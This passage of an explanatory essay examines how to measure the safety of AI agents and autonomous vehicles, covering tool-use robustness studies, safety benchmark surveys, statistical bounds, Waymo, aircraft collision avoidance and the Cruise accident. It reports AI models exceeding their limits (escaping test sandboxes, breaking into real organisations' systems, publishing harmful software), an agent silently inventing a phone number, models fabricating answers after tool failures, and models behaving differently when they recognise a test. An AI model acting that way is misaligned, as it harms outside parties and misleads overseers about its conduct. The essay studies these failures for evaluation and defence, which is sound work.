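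A change in feedback can produce this kind of error. Suppose the monitoring service is down 5% of the time, and the storage agent treats the empty result as a quiet reading. The probability that it deletes a live volume after two readings rises from 0.002 to 0.012. A third reading lowers it only to 0.010, because an outage makes all three readings empty. If the agent works through 1,000 volumes during an outage, and 200 of them are live, it deletes all 200. In a test where monitoring never failed, it would have deleted about two of them.

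### Training in a world that stays the same

Lv and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one version to imitate examples of successful tool use and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. The tasks were simple place look-ups and calculations in an artificial environment, with 6,050 samples for training and 880 for testing. Both versions succeeded on nearly every task when the environment stayed the same.

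The researchers then changed the tasks in controlled ways. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with the unchanged tasks. The last row gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the model correctly declined to answer.

| Change to the environment | Before training | After 800 steps of imitation | After 800 steps with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
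| Feedback directs the agent to a different tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Tools depend on one another in the reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| A necessary tool fails for good | 12.2% declined | 0.2% declined | 99.6% declined |

Imitation made the model better at the original tasks but more fragile when they changed. The untrained model had less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the difference in the first three rows. It does not explain the last row, where training almost eliminated correct refusals.

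According to the paper's text, robustness declines as training goes on, but its table does not show this for the first three changes. The drops were already 67.7, 48.2 and 39.9 points after 200 steps of imitation, and all three were smaller after 800.

The two training methods led to different mistakes. When the researchers replaced tool names with random labels, the imitation-trained model often called the wrong tool, while the model trained by reinforcement learning made fewer errors. When feedback named a replacement tool, the imitation-trained model tended to treat the message as a success and continue with its plan, while the other model switched tools. Both models did worse when a tool returned an empty result, which gives no such guidance. They also did much worse when the dependencies between tools were reversed, often following the old order even though the documentation stated the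 new one. Simple format changes had little effect.

The unsolvable tasks are the most relevant to safety. After a fatal error, the imitation-trained model answered as if the tool had worked. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that its rewards taught it to make up answers, because every training task had a solution and declining to answer earned no reward. Claude made a similar mistake in the tests by Trinh and colleagues: it wrote that it was stuck, but still submitted an answer.

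The proposed remedy is to alter 30% of the training examples. Some contain unexpected feedback followed by a suitable correction, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some have reworded tool names and descriptions. The retrained model's accuracy on the first three changes did not collapse, so it does not simply refuse everything.

However, each kind of example helped mainly with the problem it resembled. Training with only the fatal errors raised correct refusals to 99.2% but left drops of 38.9, 36.5 and 31.7 points on the other tests. Lv and colleagues write that they generated the alterations without knowing which ones the test used, but their examples of altered feedback include redirection to another tool, which the test also uses. The training may therefore help less with changes that nobody anticipated.

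The experiment used one small model from 2024 in a synthetic sandbox, so the sizes of the drops are a poor guide to current agents. But it does show that a model can learn to ignore feedback if the feedback in its training examples never reports that something went wrong.

Robots can have the same weakness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 programs that control a simulated robot arm, whose normal success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. When the researchers changed something during a run, such as moving an object or blocking the camera, success fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Some programs kept making the same grasping movement after the object was gone. A buyer comparing only normal scores would have chosen FastWAM (97.8%) over π0.5 (93.3%), but FastWAM succeeded less often when conditions changed during the run (70.1% against 73.8%).

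How well a program handled scene changes made before a run did not reliably predict how well it handled changes during the run. One program succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the object's destination beforehand, but 29.2% when they moved it partway through. For camera changes, the rates were 6.3% beforehand and 60.8% partway through. Two programs designed for robustness lost 27.8 and 29.7 points when the scene changed during the run, slightly more than average.

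### What safety benchmarks leave out

Most tests of agent safety also use simplified settings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026.

| Environment | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A language model imitates the tools' responses | 1 |
| Sandbox with isolated or artificial tools | 34 |
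| Real tools in an isolated container | 4 |
| Live websites or other real systems | 1 |

Li and colleagues found no benchmark whose results had been validated against data on real incidents. So if one storage agent behaves unsafely in 10% of a benchmark's tasks and another in 20%, we can't tell whether the first would cause fewer accidents in real use, let alone half as many. The survey also found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety changes over long use. In 24 of the 40 benchmarks, the score covers only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every task could look perfectly safe.

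The survey argues that less realistic tests make agents look safer. In OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the vulnerable tasks even when the request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the figure was 23.9% for the safest agent. This comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks use different tasks and models, and the ToolEmu figure covers only that one agent. One reason to take the argument seriously is that an agent may pass a test because it lacks the skill to do damage, and a more capable successor would have that skill.

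Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. The table shows the share of unsafe results for three of the models on three of those four benchmarks.

| Model | Carries out harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Obeys instructions hidden in data (AgentDojo) | Breaks rules to reach a target (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
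| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok was the least safe of the twelve models on the first and third of these measures and the safest on the second. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, and got 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the rankings show no sign of agreement.

The four benchmarks measure different dangers, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The fourth, InjecAgent, also gave ten of the twelve models a score of zero, so it could hardly rank them. The disagreement is still a good reason not to treat a single score as a measure of general safety. None of these benchmarks was designed to measure whether an agent deletes a volume on too little evidence.

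### Trying agents on real tasks

A more realistic benchmark would still need tasks that a program can set up and score hundreds of times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement can make scores too high or too low. Scores can be too high because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and test questions can leak into training data. Benchmarks also leave out much of the vagueness and mess of real work. An agent with the necessary skill can still score too low if it meets a usage limit or a CAPTCHA. Running hundreds of tasks also limits how much testers can spend on each one.

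Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose open-world evaluations. Testers give an agent one or a few long, real tasks, help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and read its logs closely instead of relying on a score.

For their first trial, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how it handled the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review than in the programming. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

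People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had already received the login details it could not find. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25. Almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, without being asked, the agent delegated these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

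Apple's form also required a phone number. The agent had asked for help with the login details, but it made up the phone number, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers found out only when they reviewed the logs. A test that recorded only whether the app reached the store would have counted the run as a success. Apple's reviewers accepted the form, as well as an app whose sound switch did nothing. For anyone deciding what the agent may do unsupervised, the invented number matters more than the successful publication, because the same behavior could put a false entry in a medical or financial record.

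Nobody can repeat such a realistic trial exactly. Apple may change its rules, the web will change, and a later agent might find a description of the trial online. One run is also not enough to rank agents or measure reliability, since an agent that fails four times out of five could still have produced this result. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits because they want to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions, which gives institutions time to prepare. A single run is much less useful for estimating how often an agent does harm.

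Open-world tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with groups of agents, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

### Tests that reached real systems

A test can affect outsiders even when testers believe it is sealed off. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that in six of them, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

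The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments.

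| Model | What it could observe | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company's systems and data | That the system was real, though in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Real outside services, including a public software registry | That publishing harmful software would be a real attack if the internet were real, but that it was in a simulation | Published the software, which ran on 15 real systems |
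| Internal research model, one run | A target in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | That the target was real | Stopped, but only after breaking in |

Mythos 5 concluded that the situation was staged partly because it did not recognise the issuers of some security certificates and because the date was 2026, which it took as proof. Neither was good evidence. A model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, so it should expect unfamiliar names and later dates in the real world too. It never revisited this mistaken conclusion, so when real security scanners began to install its software, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

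Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The false instructions support this view, although Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. The Opus 4.7 runs fit it least well, because the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Only the newest model stopped on its own. Anthropic warns against reading much into that, because each model faced a different exercise and nobody had planned a comparison.

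The six runs were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but this is not the rate at which the models would attack a real system they could reach. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many of the runs had an open path to the internet.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the problem, and later informed Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. It has promised wider monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside companies. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Clearer instructions would be easy to write, but they work only if the model follows them. Blocking every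 address outside the scope does not depend on the model's judgement, but the block must be secure enough that the model cannot get past it, and OpenAI's was not.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta was still investigating. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator who wrote to Meta about the incident, cited press reports that this too was a capture-the-flag exercise. The radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what the model did.

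In its account, Meta attributes the access to a mistake by the testers but does not explain the model's choice. If the model had been told it was offline and saw no sign otherwise, it needs a better test environment. If it noticed that its target was real and continued anyway, it also needs different training. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies without knowing what the model was told and what it concluded.

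### How sure an agent should be that nothing is real

A designer can treat whether a target is real or simulated as one more hidden part of the state. Suppose finishing an exercise is worth 1 if the target is simulated and −50 if it is real. The storage agent's threshold then applies, so the agent should continue only if the probability that the target is real is below 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose also that one exercise in 1,000 is connected to real systems by mistake. The odds that the target is real start at 1 to 999, so the agent can reasonably begin. It then sees something 30 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds rise to 30 to 999, a probability of 2.9%, and the agent should stop and ask, even though the target is still almost certainly simulated. An agent that acts on whichever explanation is more likely, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, will continue long after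 it should have stopped.

Realistic tests make it harder for an agent to judge whether a target is real. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity exercises often include lifelike details, so a lifelike target is not clear evidence that anything is wrong. If a simulated company looks exactly like a real one, observing it doesn't change the odds that it is real. The agent needs other evidence, such as a list of permitted targets that it can verify.

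The same confusion can arise in ordinary work. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had been working in a test environment.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can also recognise a test correctly and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Kapoor and colleagues write that leading models increasingly do this, and cite recent work by Anthropic, Apollo and OpenAI that documents it across several generations. In their own trial, they told the agent that it was being evaluated, because they thought that hiding this was becoming impractical and that future models might read about such trials anyway.

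They argue that an agent's awareness of being tested does little harm to a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. Awareness matters more in a test of how an agent chooses to behave. In their trial, for example, the agent knew that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for one.

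The effect on a measured rate of harm depends on four quantities. Let f be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, and g the share of real runs in which it wrongly believes so. Let h₁ be its rate of harmful actions when it believes it is being tested, and h₂ the rate when it believes the setting is real. Then

harm rate in real use − harm rate in the test = (f − g) × (h₂ − h₁)

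The table shows two invented models, both with f at 80% and g at 10%.

| Model | h₁ | h₂ | Harm rate in the test | Harm rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only when tested | 0% | 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Careless only when tested | 5% | 0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The test makes the first model look safer than it is and the second look more dangerous. Mythos 5 and the internal research model behaved more like the second, because believing that nothing was real made them more willing to attack. All the harm such a model does in real use comes from mistaking real settings for tests.

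Testers rarely know these quantities. They can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may leave its suspicions out, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's stated beliefs can be less accurate than the information in its hidden states. Testers can also present the same choice once as an open test and once as ordinary work. If the model accepts these labels, the comparison gives a rough estimate of the difference between h₁ and h₂. The problem is most serious for benchmarks that look for a model's unwanted tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. Li and colleagues count only six of these among the 40, and all six run in sandboxes, which a model may easily recognise.

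Under the formula, testers can close the gap in two ways. They can make tests so lifelike that the model suspects it is being tested equally often in tests and in real work, so that f equals g. But a model that has met many lifelike tests has more reason to suspect that a real system is also a test. If it is careless when it suspects a test, this increases the harm in real use. Testers can also train the model to behave the same way whatever it believes about the setting, so that h₁ equals h₂. This is difficult in cybersecurity exercises, where the model is supposed to attack systems even though doing so elsewhere would be a crime. The model then has to base its behaviour on whether it has permission to access a particular system, which testers can state explicitly and enforce through the network.

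## How much evidence shows that a deployed agent is safe

Even if an agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, a tester has to decide how many clean runs are enough. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

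The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record of that length with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect record over 23 runs, the number of games in the CivBench analysis, would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 8. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

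A good agent can also fail such a test. The storage agent's three-reading plan deletes a live volume with probability 0.0002, well below a limit of 0.001. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, but the agent has a 45% chance of failing at least once in that many runs. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.7 ÷ n, so a tester who wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,700 runs. The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

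### When clean runs count for less

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 deletions on each of 30 days, and the agent fails only when the monitoring service is down, with each outage lasting a whole day. The tester then has 30 observations rather than 3,000, and the upper bound on the share of days on which the agent fails is 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 5% of real work happens in conditions that the test left out, the 3,000 clean runs put no limit on the failure rate there. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%.

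A new version of the model raises the same difficulty for every earlier run at once. If the change is small, the old record is still some evidence of safety, but judging how much requires an argument about what changed, in addition to the formula.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, similarly estimates that it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate of one fatal crash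 per 100 million miles.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its record includes fatal crashes, so the zero-failure formula does not apply. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. That is one per 63.5 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. We can conclude almost nothing from this comparison, because a fleet that matched the average driver would have two or more fatal crashes over that distance 47% of the time. Zipper also reports Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

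Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge fatalities separately. Instead, it compares more frequent kinds of crashes and counts them regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

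Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties and on the same types of road, including drunk and tired drivers. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

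The evidence from single cities varies in strength. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which puts the upper bound on its crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. It also reports none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the reported "100%" reduction is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers in Atlanta. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury category, marking it "unknown", while waiting for the police report.

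*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general result. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The researchers depended on Waymo for the mileage, which no other company provides. They also had to read and classify crash reports by hand, and concluded that the present system could not monitor a large expansion.

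Raw crash counts can make a deployed agent look more or less safe than it is. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to under six in 2026. More cars on the road explain much of the rise. Part of the fall may come from a 2025 federal rule change that, according to IIHS, ended the requirement to report very minor incidents.

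Critics object most often to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Koopman adds that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer to the objection about empty cars, but it doesn't address the choice of roads or the weather.

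A different comparison group can change the result. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compares Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whom robotaxis would replace. Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but Gothamist reports that its rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times as high. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi service, but the study compares driving in different cities. Waymo also counts only about three severe crashes through June 2026, so a ratio of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

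The pooled record also covers many versions of the software. Koopman suggested to Zipper that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools the versions because smaller samples give less certain results, but the pooled record doesn't show whether the current version is as safe as the average of the earlier ones. An update can also fail to fix the problem it was meant to fix. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

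Waymo's experience on freeways shows that a good safety record may not hold outside the conditions in which it was earned. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones, yet three of its cars later drove into the same closed stretch of road, though nobody was hurt. Cars running the same program can all make the same mistake together, which three human drivers would seldom do, so a fleet's miles are less independent than those of the people it is compared with.

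### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aircraft collision avoidance is a narrower task, since the system gives only a few kinds of advice about one kind of danger. Airliners carry a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The established version, TCAS II, applies fixed rules to the predicted time and distance of closest approach. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed in advance by treating the encounter as a POMDP.

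The state includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they are closest, and any advice already given. Sensors measure these quantities imperfectly, so in flight the system holds a belief over possible states. Pilots also take time to respond. If a pilot has a one in six chance of starting to respond in each second, the average delay is five seconds, and 16% of pilots would still not have begun after ten. A table computed from such a model favours advice that still works if the pilot is late.

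A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach, using a very large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts and changes of advice. In flight, the system averages the table's entries, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible state, and chooses the advice with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a harmless encounter, where the penalty is 0 for staying silent and 1 for "climb", and 0.1 to a dangerous one, where the penalties are 100 and 5. Silence then has an expected penalty of 10 and "climb" one of 1.4, so the system alerts the pilot even though the encounter is probably harmless.

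This averaging is a shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A storage agent that reasoned this way would have no reason to run a second check. The shortcut does little harm in an aircraft, where new measurements arrive every second regardless of what the system advises.

Developers test the table on simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of how aircraft fly, which are based on recorded radar data. The main measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine tenths of the risk, after counting any near collisions it causes. Testers have to consider the ratio together with the alert rate, since a system could cut needless alerts by alerting less often.

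ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, accepts ACAS X as an alternative to the current version of TCAS. The two systems have to work together when one aircraft carries ACAS X and the other carries TCAS. ICAO says ACAS X produces fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals, in which the advice switches between climbing and descending. EUROCAE (2023), a European standards body, describes the system in its standard for airliners as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that such systems alone do "not ensure safe separation in every case".

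Flight tests provide different evidence from the simulations. One FAA project tested ACAS Xr, a variant for helicopters, in three flight campaigns on three aircraft, at least two of which were drones. Three campaigns are too few to put a useful bound on how often a rare failure occurs, but they can show whether the sensors, the table and the pilot's display work together. The project's tasks included recommending how to filter out excessive false tracks, which are aircraft that appear on the display but do not exist.

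ICAO's acceptance allows airlines to use ACAS X but doesn't show how many do. The U.S. House's *ALERT Act* (2026) proposed a committee to recommend how to require the airliner version on selected aircraft, which implies that the United States had no such requirement when the bill was drafted.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still ran over her, then stopped. It then drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with her pinned underneath, but she survived.

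The engineering firm Exponent investigated the collision for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify them as a person or track them. It also classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull the car out of traffic. After a frontal impact, it would have kept the car where it was.

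Pulling over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for a state in which a faulty or damaged vehicle endangers people least. This makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the designers had made the choice of fallback depend on a classification of the collision that could be wrong, and the fallback caused the harm. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. Identifying the most likely type of collision does not show whether the probability is that low.

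Counting miles would have been unlikely to reveal this fault in advance. Ten million miles without such an accident would have shown only that such accidents happened less than once in 3.3 million miles. A tester could have found the fault much sooner by simulating a person under the car. Cruise's conduct after the accident was a separate failure. Zipper reports that California regulators fined the company for being less than truthful about what happened, and that General Motors closed it in December 2024.

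### Looking for rare failures

Importance sampling is a way to search for rare failures and still estimate how often they occur. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in simulation, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ p(x) ÷ q(x), summed over the runs that failed

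In ordinary simulation, 10,000 runs of the storage agent's three-reading plan would produce about two failures, too few for a reliable estimate. Suppose the tester makes half of the volumes live instead of a fifth, and lets each check miss half of them instead of a tenth. The agent now fails in 6.25% of runs, or about 625 times. Each failure has the weight

(0.2 ÷ 0.5) × (0.1 ÷ 0.5)³ = 0.0032

and 0.0625 × 0.0032 gives the correct rate of 0.0002. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need 3.3 million runs to match it.

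This precise estimate is only as accurate as p(x). If the checks actually miss 40% of live volumes, the true failure rate is 0.0128 and the tester's estimate is wrong, despite its precision. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that results from a learned simulator count as evidence only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions that system will meet.

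### Releasing in stages and watching for failures

After a simulation, a company can release an agent to a few users and expand if nothing goes wrong. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ n, so another n runs should contain at most about three failures on average, while another 10n could contain 30. Doubling the total number of runs at each stage is therefore much less risky than going from a pilot project to all customers at once. If even three failures would be too many, the early stages need snapshots, human approval or some other way to limit the damage.

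Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures before the next stage. If an agent wrongly deletes a storage volume that a payroll program reads every 30 days, the deletion can look like a success for weeks. The people monitoring the agent also need to know how often it acted, so that they can calculate a failure rate. Researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's rivals, for example, because they lack mileage figures.

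### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence for each claim. Waymo bases its decision to release a new version on one, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on whether that process works. The most useful part for an outsider is the list of assumptions, because it shows which changes would make the argument invalid. A safety case for the storage agent might include these claims:

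| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes a live volume in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 clean runs on real requests | Runs are independent and requests stay similar | The model, prompt or type of request changes |
| An owner can restore any deleted volume for 30 days | Regular restoration tests | The same command cannot delete the snapshots | The storage provider changes its delete command |
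| It cannot touch volumes outside its project | Attempts to do so all fail | No broader access token is within its reach | Anyone adds a credential to the machine |

The third assumption was false at PocketOS. Writing it down would have given somebody a reason to look for broad access tokens, though it would not have prevented the deletion. A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to leave out awkward assumptions, so someone independent needs to examine the case.

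### What language-model agents lack

A robotaxi company can limit its cars to certain streets and weather, but users of a general language-model agent can ask for almost anything, in any wording, with whatever tools they have connected. Nobody can write down p(x), the probability of each request. Testers can still search for inputs that make the agent fail, and each one they find may be worth fixing, but they cannot calculate from the number of failures how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

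A record of 30,000 runs may describe an agent that no longer exists, because a developer can replace the model behind it within months and users change the agent's instructions and tools in the meantime. All copies of a model also share its mistakes, as the three robotaxis on the closed freeway did.

Realistic runs are also expensive. In the App Store trial, building and submitting one app cost $25, so 30,000 repetitions would cost $750,000 and give Apple's reviewers 30,000 apps to review. Sandboxes are much cheaper, but none of the 40 benchmarks surveyed had been checked against real incidents. Safety research on robots controlled by similar models is no further along. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness, a unified design for run-time safety and standardised evaluation among the open problems.

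Public accounts of accidents such as the PocketOS deletion don't include how many similar tasks went well. The companies that run the models and tools log every call, so for a destructive command such as deletion, they could publish the number of calls and how many somebody later reversed or reported as a mistake. These figures would miss unnoticed failures, but outsiders could compare known failures with total calls, as they can compare Waymo's crashes with its mileage.

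A company can also narrow the agent's job until the missing evidence is feasible to collect. An agent that may delete only temporary volumes, in one project, with a fixed model and a 30-day snapshot, faces few enough conditions for a tester to list. It can also complete 3,000 runs in ordinary work while the snapshots limit the damage from its mistakes.
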